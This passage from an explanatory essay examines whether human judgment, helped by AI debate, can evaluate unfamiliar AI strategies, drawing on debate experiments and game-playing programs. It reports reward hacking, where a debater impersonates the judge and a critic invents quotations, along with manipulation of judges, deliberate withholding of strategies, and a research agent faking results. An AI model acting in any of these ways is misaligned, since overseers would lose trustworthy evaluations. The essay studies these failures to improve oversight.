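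In an invented example, a health assistant chooses between plans for a user who wants to get fitter. At first, its reward is the user's daily step count in thousands. After the user complains of exhaustion, the reward also includes 2 points for each hour of sleep.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 5 | 14 | 24 |
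| B | 9 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| C, which slowly damages a knee | 13 | 8 | 13 | 29 |

The scheme works well if the assistant can choose only between A and B. It picks A, the user objects, and from then on it prefers B without anyone having to judge each new plan. But if it later discovers C, which beats B on steps and equals it on sleep, it will prefer C as long as steps count for anything. Changing the weights can't fix this unless the assistant ignores steps altogether. Somebody has to notice the damage to the knee and then add a signal for it to the reward.

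Silver and Sutton reply that signs of human concern can change the reward. They say that in the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips without limit, people's alarm could alter the reward before the AI used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals, and they concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

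The evidence for this reply is fairly good when failures are easy to see and do little harm. The StarCraft and tokamak researchers both fixed their problems once they noticed them. Dharna and colleagues are less optimistic about such fixes, because retraining after each exploit cannot reliably prevent the next unforeseen one.

The scheme also brings back part of the labeling gap. The network that turns signals into a reward learns from human feedback, so it is a reward model too. It is trained on the combinations of signals that earlier policies produced, so it has to extrapolate when a new strategy produces a combination that no user has reacted to. The agent may then find a combination that the network overrates, just as Karpathy's imaginary AlphaGo would find overrated board positions.

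The gap is probably smaller at this level. Many different strategies lead to the same few results, and users react to what happened to them, which they may know better than any expert. But they can react only to effects they notice. Someone who saw only the NetHack agent's 40% success rate would have been pleased with it. The agent can also influence how users react. Dharna and colleagues point out that chatbots trained to be helpful or persuasive may tell users what they already believe instead of what is true, which would count as success if measured by user satisfaction.

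### Slow and irreversible outcomes

Some outcomes come too late or too rarely to train on. Winning NetHack is so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from, so developers usually reward the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon killing monsters and did not try to go deeper. A developer who replaces a slow outcome with a faster one is again relying on a proxy.

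Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could plan with a world model, which predicts the consequences of their actions. This saves time, but the agent may exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018, researchers trained an agent to play the video game Doom entirely inside a learned world model. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and even put out fireballs as they formed, which doesn't work in the real game. The researchers explained that such an agent tends to visit situations far from the model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

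According to Silver and Sutton, one advantage of slow outcomes is that they may limit how quickly AI can improve itself. A new drug, for example, still needs trials, which take time.

Irreversible outcomes are a more serious problem. Harris reports on a 2025 panel at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad discussed the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. A person adjusts them in real time, and in principle an agent could learn the job by trial and error. But a single error could make the beam melt the pipe that carries it. "You don't really want to do that mistake twice," she said. Silver, another panelist, agreed that trial and error belongs in areas where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them to avoid big ones.

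This is a large concession when the strategy is unfamiliar, because people may not know beforehand whether a mistake would be small. A simulator can help if it is accurate for behavior that nobody has tried. Without one, the only feedback available before an irreversible act is someone's opinion of the plan, and Silver and Sutton want to replace that kind of prejudgment.

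## The view that debating AIs can help people judge unfamiliar behavior

Some researchers think AI can help people judge unfamiliar plans. A manager who can't tell whether a strange strategy is brilliant or reckless may be able to tell once someone points out the right detail. An AI that can invent the strategy can probably also find its flaws. So developers could train AIs to criticize each other's proposals in front of a human judge, and people's ability to judge new behavior might then improve as the AIs do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known method of this kind in *AI safety via debate*.

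### How a debate works

1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, receive a question, such as what an agent should do next.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and reinforcement learning makes both AIs better at winning.

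The two debaters, Alice and Bob, can be copies of one network that learns by self-play, as the strongest Go programs do. People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the AI can answer or act without a debate.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, because a capable opponent will expose any dishonesty. Neither AI has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

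### An example with a small question at the end

Suppose an AI runs a cold store for frozen food, which must stay below −18°C. Alice proposes chilling the store to −28°C every night and switching the compressors off from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m., when electricity costs most. The manager has never heard of anyone doing this.

Bob objects that the food will get too warm. Alice answers that the store warms by 2 degrees an hour, so it will reach only −20°C. Bob attacks the weakest step in her argument, the warming rate, which was measured with the doors shut. He says that while trucks are loading, the store warms by 4 degrees an hour and would reach −12°C. Alice replies that no trucks load between 4 and 8. The manager now only has to check the loading schedule. If it lists a truck at 5 p.m., Bob wins and Alice becomes less likely to make such proposals. If it doesn't, Alice wins, and training reinforces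 a good strategy that nobody had used.

The manager never checked the warming rates. Bob had good reason to challenge them if they were wrong, so his silence is evidence that they were right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in software, where a dispute over a large code change narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a library is in use.

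### Why one line of argument might be enough

A single debate leaves out most of the arguments the AIs could have made. To explain why one debate may still be enough, Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and assume the AIs can compute anything.

| What the fast judge does | Questions it can settle | Class |
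|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Those it can work out quickly | P |
| Checks one AI's answer | Those whose answers it can check quickly, even if they are hard to find | NP |
| Judges a debate | Those that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation | PSPACE |

"AI safety via debate" compares ways of training AI to classes of problems in complexity theory. It compares learning from demonstrations to P, the problems that can be solved efficiently, and learning from human judgments, which is how a simulated robot learned to backflip, to NP, the problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Debate with optimal play corresponds to PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger than NP, so debate might let people supervise answers they could not check directly.

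For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below 1 million. She must also say how many are below 500,000. She says 41,538, which leaves 36,960 for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and tests whether that number is prime.

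Similarly, an amateur Go player can't judge a champion program's move, but can watch another copy of the program reply to it, follow the game to the end and count the score. The rules of Go determine the score, so a debate of this kind ends in a grounded reward. Most debates would end in a person's judgment, and Irving and colleagues stress that the complexity results are only an analogy for those.

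### Assistants and critics

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in the same year. In this method, developers train simple agents with human feedback, then use them to help people evaluate a more capable agent, which then helps people evaluate the next one. When people train an AI to write novels, for example, assistants could do part of the evaluation so that a person doesn't have to read every novel in full.

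In a simpler alternative to debate, one AI writes a critique and a person reads it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. One of those studies found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticize, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up as AIs improve.

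### Experiments with judges who lacked information

Early experiments imitated a judge who knows less than the AIs by hiding information from the judge. Irving and colleagues trained a network, which served as the judge, to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. It was correct 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then had an honest player and a liar each name a digit and take turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge chose the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false answer at the start.

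Studies in 2023 and 2024 hid a text passage from the judge instead. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That is a rather weak alternative to compare debate with, since nobody would choose an adviser who must lie half the time. Debate's advantage also shrank when judges could read the passage, which Elasky and colleagues think suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence for the judge. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

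Elasky and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and showed them the whole task and the proposed solution. A critic chose whether to agree with the solution, and the consultant defended its own work, so neither had to lie. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. The last column shows debate's improvement over consultancy, in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

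| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique was nearly as useful as a full debate.

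### Training against a weaker judge

Those experiments tested models that had already been trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence so far on using debate to supply the training reward. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, and the other, Bob, criticized it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

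When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. She did not learn to do this when she trained with Bob. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

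However, this worked only after the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored, and soon won almost every time. The researchers stopped this by limiting each critique to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge further, Bob bluffed and made up quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice write a rebuttal then brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them.

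### People judging unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). The 507 participants were divided among five conditions, and about as many started with a true general belief about their topic as with a false one. In the basic debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

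Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. This is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, and guessing would score 50%. Combining several people's verdicts by vote, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having them discuss the question in a group added nothing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

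No one in these experiments had to judge a strategy that was new to everyone. The hidden passages were ordinary text that the judges could have understood if allowed to read it. Carro and colleagues chose topics that were new to the judges, but experts already knew the answers, and the judges evaluated statements rather than strategies. The Google DeepMind study comes closest, because Alice discovered her impersonation trick during training and debate kept it from spreading.

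There is much more evidence that debate helps people catch exploits than that it would help them accept valuable strategies that look wrong, such as those that experts sometimes dismiss in games. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, debate made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, but barely changed how often they rejected a correct one.

### Arguments too long to check

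The complexity analogy assumes that Bob can find any false step, but real AIs have limited computing power. Suppose Alice claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he picks a range at random, Alice's claim about it will probably be true.

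An AI could defend a bad plan with an argument thousands of steps long, in which one step is wrong but no one can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, and it could be serious for unfamiliar strategies.

One solution is to have the AIs write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. For a large code change, though, the full argument would include an explanation of every part.

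Prover-estimator debate avoids this by letting Bob be uncertain:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further.
4. This continues until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

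At each level, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and loses if she is wrong. Suppose she hides one false claim among ten and neither AI can find it. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error there is about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little, without Bob having to find the flaw.

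Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this with computing power roughly comparable to Alice's. But his work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break a problem into few pieces at a time.

A true argument also has to be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts must not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. The number ρ measures how far doubts can grow. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. If a plan works only when ten conditions all hold, its ρ is 10, because a 5% doubt about each could mean a 50% chance of failure. An honest Alice can expect to earn at least

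1 / ρ^(d + 1)

where d is the depth of the breakdown and a reward of 1 is the most she can earn in the final round. For a depth of 3, that guarantee is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the plan. Rewards this small may be hard for training to pick up. A false argument still loses on average if it is unstable, so the cost falls on good strategies that depend on many things going right. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers found and fixed the error.

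### Persuasive debaters

A debater can also win by swaying the judge. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI is more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to persuade.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether having an equally persuasive opponent is enough to stop a debater from misleading judges. They had AIs debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, and rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or early anchoring on a favorable point. Across 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Speaking order mattered more, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when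 it spoke second.

The test put debate at a disadvantage in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the manipulation. Only about 30% of judges identified the manipulative side on their own. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, which suggests that a good opponent could have helped by exposing the manipulation.

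To reduce the advantage of speaking first, Irving and colleagues suggest having both AIs speak at the same time, or holding two debates with the order reversed. Word limits and votes among several judges may also help, but word limits stop a critic from explaining subtle errors. In the cold-store example, the best protection is the loading schedule, because an eloquent debater can't change what it shows.

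### When neither debater knows

Suppose restarting the cold store's compressors every day wears them out within a year, and neither Alice nor Bob knows this. Bob won't mention it, so the manager may approve the plan even after an honest and careful debate. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice and Bob as a single network, and copies of one network are especially likely to share such gaps, much as the ensemble members discussed earlier can agree and all be wrong.

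Using separate networks might help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models, but it did not improve panels made of a single model. However, the experiments tested this variety in judges rather than debaters, and models from different companies still learn from much the same human text. When Kenton and colleagues used a critic that did not train alongside Alice, results were no better than with no critic.

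Prover-estimator debate handles this well when Bob recognizes that he is uncertain. If he has no data on daily restarts, he can give a low probability to the claim that they are harmless, and Alice must then support it. But if both AIs are confidently wrong, nothing in the debate reveals the mistake. Irving and colleagues say that debate is not designed to solve the problems an AI has in conditions unlike those in its training, and that developers will need other methods for those.

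Debaters may also be unable to justify some good strategies step by step. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that some knowledge may come only from experience with many examples, as good taste in research does. An AI could be right about such a strategy and still lose the debate.

### A safety case built on debate

Their paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a sealed datacenter for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacenter. The argument has four parts:

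1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during use, because debates about the agent's latest actions keep training it.
4. A few errors can't cause a disaster.

The third part resembles the relabeling loop, with debates replacing unaided human labels. The fourth is the low-stakes assumption. It holds when the damage from any single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with what is at stake. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and the error bound is 0.1%, it makes about two bad choices per run. If sabotage requires ten, the agent is probably safe, but if one is enough, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible because they can't predict where the judges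 will go wrong.

This kind of error bound applies to the average error, so it can be very low even if the judges are wrong about every rare strategy. The reward model's average error in the first worked example has the same limitation. The bound protects against a bad strategy becoming common, which is also what relabeling does best.

The first part requires the debaters to explore enough strategies. An AI might deliberately avoid some strategies. For example, it might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it, so that training never reinforces it. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable guarantees a major gap, and they don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

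Even an AI that hides nothing may never find a good strategy. Debate gives it a reason to look for one. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation, and Bob can win by naming somewhere better. But as with relabeling, people can judge only what the AIs propose. Debate can help people recognize a good strategy once an AI proposes it, but developers need other methods, such as exploration bonuses, to help AIs find one.

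## Whether experts reject good strategies because they are new: evidence from games

Most of these proposals at some point require a person to judge an unfamiliar strategy. If people underrate good strategies because they are unfamiliar, relabeling and active querying would pass that mistake on to the AI, and debate might not correct it. Games are a useful place to look for such mistakes because experts often say what they think of a move when they see it, and the result later gives some evidence of whether they were right.

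Experts may never think of a good strategy, or they may see it and reject it. Only rejection is a problem when raters compare strategies, since they don't have to invent what they judge. Much of the famous evidence from games shows only that experts had not thought of a good strategy.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, says in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth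 line.

Google announced after the match that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. The estimate presumably came from the part of AlphaGo that imitates people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how an earlier version, similar to the one that played Lee, chose its moves:

1. A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games played on an internet server. It picked the human's actual move 57% of the time.
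2. A value network learned to predict the winner from a given position. It trained on 30 million positions from games that AlphaGo played against itself, so its target was a grounded reward.
3. In each new position, a search tried out sequences of moves. It evaluated the positions it reached by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a fast simulated game.
4. AlphaGo played the move that the search had tried most often.

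At each step, the search followed the move with the highest

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. Human habit therefore affects how soon the search tries a move, but its influence fades as the search tries the move more often.

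Suppose a familiar move has a P of 0.5, a strange one has a P of 1 in 10,000, and both have the same Q. The search tries the strange move only after the familiar move's bonus has fallen to the strange move's level, when 0.5 / (1 + N) = 0.0001. That takes 4,999 tries of the familiar move. If the strange move leads to better positions, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. A KL penalty, by contrast, would stay the same however good the move turned out to be.

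AlphaGo also had a stronger policy network, which had improved through self-play, but the search worked better with the one that imitated people. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more diverse set of promising moves. So human habits were a good guide to which moves to search first, even though the program could end up choosing other moves.

### What a professional would have said at the time

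Silver recalls that some Go players were so shocked they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with DeepMind colleagues in London, remembers that their narrator, Lucas Baker, was taken aback and spent some time trying to work out the reason for Move 37. The group remained uncertain about the game for the next hour or two. Lee came to admire the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying he had thought of the program as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until the move changed his mind.

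Nobody asked professionals to compare Move 37 with an ordinary move before they knew the result, so we can only infer how they would have labeled it. With a few seconds to choose, as in some of the experiments described earlier, most would probably have preferred the ordinary move or said they couldn't tell. A tie would have pulled the two scores together. If four in five professionals had preferred the ordinary move, its score under the Bradley–Terry formula would have been higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, and training would have pushed the policy away from Move 37. They would probably have answered differently after the game, but by then they had seen AlphaGo win.

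The win does not prove the move was necessary. AlphaGo won three other games without it, and might have won this one with an ordinary move. The Go professional An Younggil called the move "rare and intriguing" but also praised Lee's reply, and thought control of the game shifted several times afterward.

Experts misread some of AlphaGo's moves for a different reason. The program maximized its chance of winning, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the same game, commentators thought move 167 looked like a blatant mistake. People who judge moves by territory will tend to underrate safe moves that give up points, and telling them that the program maximizes its chance of winning might be enough to correct this.

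### Strategies that experts had avoided

Poker offers better evidence that experts reject strategies they have already seen. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, partly by using overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, says in Dharna and colleagues' collection that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or perhaps $150 if they feel adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players knew about such bets but had long ignored them because they associated them with bad players who go all in for no reason.

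Overbets can work partly because they raise the share of bluffs needed for a call to break even. Someone who calls a $10,000 bet into a $100 pot risks $10,000 to win $10,100, so calling breaks even if 49.75% of such bets are bluffs. For a $100 bet, the break-even rate is one in three. A player who makes huge bets with the right mixture of excellent and worthless hands therefore gives an opponent who holds a good hand almost no basis for deciding whether to call. Brown recalls professionals thinking for five minutes when they held the second-best possible hand.

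A rater who saw only one of these hands could not tell a well-planned overbet from a foolish one, because the difference depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other hands. A rater judging the short clips used in RLHF would have the same problem. The professionals had much better information, because every evening they received a log of all the hands Libratus had held that day, but they still lost. Afterward they said they would overbet more, and Brown reports that the tactic has become much more popular in high-stakes games.

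In an earlier case, from the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself and came to choose unconventional moves for some opening rolls. Leading players adopted several of these moves after further analysis supported them. Backgammon is well suited to such analysis because one can play a position out many times and average the results. Silver, Huang and colleagues credit this method with superhuman play in the game.

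### What a program without human games kept and dropped

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports when it discovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that human players have refined over centuries. It found five common ones. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also commonly play, but it later preferred a new variation. Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and use them in top-level competition.

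The researchers also trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Agreement with experts was therefore a poor measure of strength once a program could outplay them.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human sequences of moves without ever seeing a human game, which is good evidence that much of what experts believed was sound. Similarly, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be accurately read from the network of AlphaZero, a related program that also learned without human games. Experts therefore have good reason to be suspicious of departures from standard play, even though their suspicion is sometimes wrong.

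### A strategy that an expert will not copy

In the board game Diplomacy, players control European powers and succeed largely by forming and breaking alliances. Meta AI built Diplodocus for a version in which players may not talk. Playing as Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus put most of its early effort into fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, calls this extremely unintuitive, because the fleets help little in defense and the plan fails if France attacks Germany's weak western border.

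The plan was very effective, and Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, would get better average results by adopting it. He still doesn't play the full opening, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise do well. But he has adopted another of the program's tactics, pushing for safe areas when under attack instead of defending his home territory.

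Zijlstra recognizes the strategy's merits but cares about consistency as well as the average. Dharna and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often give extra weight to the worst outcome when they make risky decisions. If raters share that preference, their low ratings might express what they want from an AI, and a developer who overrode those ratings in favor of the higher average would be making a choice about values.

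The opening also worked partly because it was unfamiliar. France often had a chance to attack, but most players didn't take it because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. The strategy may work less well once players learn otherwise, so an expert who predicts that it will fail against experienced opponents could eventually be right.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

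Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether experts can learn ideas that seem to be missing from human play. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network, where each position produces a long list of internal numbers. A concept, in their method, is a set of weights v on those numbers. They looked for the simplest v, meaning the one whose weights have the smallest total absolute size, that satisfies

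v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ stands for AlphaZero's internal numbers along the line of play it chose, and z⁻ for those along a worse line it considered and rejected. The chosen line must have at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. For concepts about avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

They then discarded most of the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates, mostly because the earlier version already knew the concept. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. The novelty test shows that human games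 represent the surviving concepts less well than AlphaZero's games do, but it doesn't show that no person has ever used them.

Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterward |
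|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to that square. The weakness mattered because in one line White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade beginners learn to avoid. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and in two of four after studying it.

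The players' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least about 0.3, because the changes varied so much between concepts. An improvement is still likely, but its size is much less certain. The study had no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

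*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. The paper doesn't give a count, but the observation suggests that experts may prefer a familiar idea even when they have just studied an unfamiliar one and can see how it applies.

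### Human Go before and after superhuman programs

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. After such programs arrived, the average quality of human moves rose by roughly 0.60 percentage points of winning chance.

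The improvement that Shin and colleagues found is larger than it may sound, because it applies to each move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared professionals' moves with a program's in a similar way, and found an average gap of 3.43 for players who won their games and 3.88 for players who lost. The improvement in Shin and colleagues' study is somewhat larger than this difference of 0.45, although the two measures may not be identical.

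Their results for novel moves, those nobody had played before in the same situation, are more relevant here. Novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones before superhuman programs appeared, and only about 0.09 points worse afterward. A rater who slightly marked down every novel move would therefore have been right on average in 1990, but the habit would be nearly useless today.

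The change could mean that players have become better at judging new ideas, or that they study with programs and play good new moves without fully understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested for memorization but did not settle what caused the improvement. If copying explains much of it, the data show that experts will accept unfamiliar moves from a source they trust, but not that they can judge such moves on their own.

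### Unfamiliar moves that defeated the programs

Trusting a strong program can also be a mistake. In the fourth game in Seoul, Lee was losing when he played Move 78, a wedge in the center of the board. Google put the chance of this move at 1 in 10,000 too. AlphaGo replied badly, but at move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87, and AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves and lost.

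A likely reason, based on the search formula, is that the search uses human probabilities for the opponent's moves as well as its own, so it would have spent little time on a reply that people hardly ever play. The commentator David Ormerod similarly suggested that the search had discarded the important line too early.

Later programs had much larger gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by rewarding it for winning games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

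The researchers blocked this trick and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, but the adversary won 95.7% of games at that setting and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it. Retraining KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

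Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. Self-play trains a program mostly on positions that strong players reach, and a strong player would not normally play like this adversary. KataGo was therefore worst at judging positions that its training covered poorly, even though it learned from the true results of its games rather than from human ratings. A person watching the ring of stones would probably have noticed the danger.

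Human teaching also covers some things that programs learn slowly through self-play. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled them. Human judgment and self-play therefore miss different things, so experts can be right to object to a move by a program that would beat them.

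### The moves that nobody remembers

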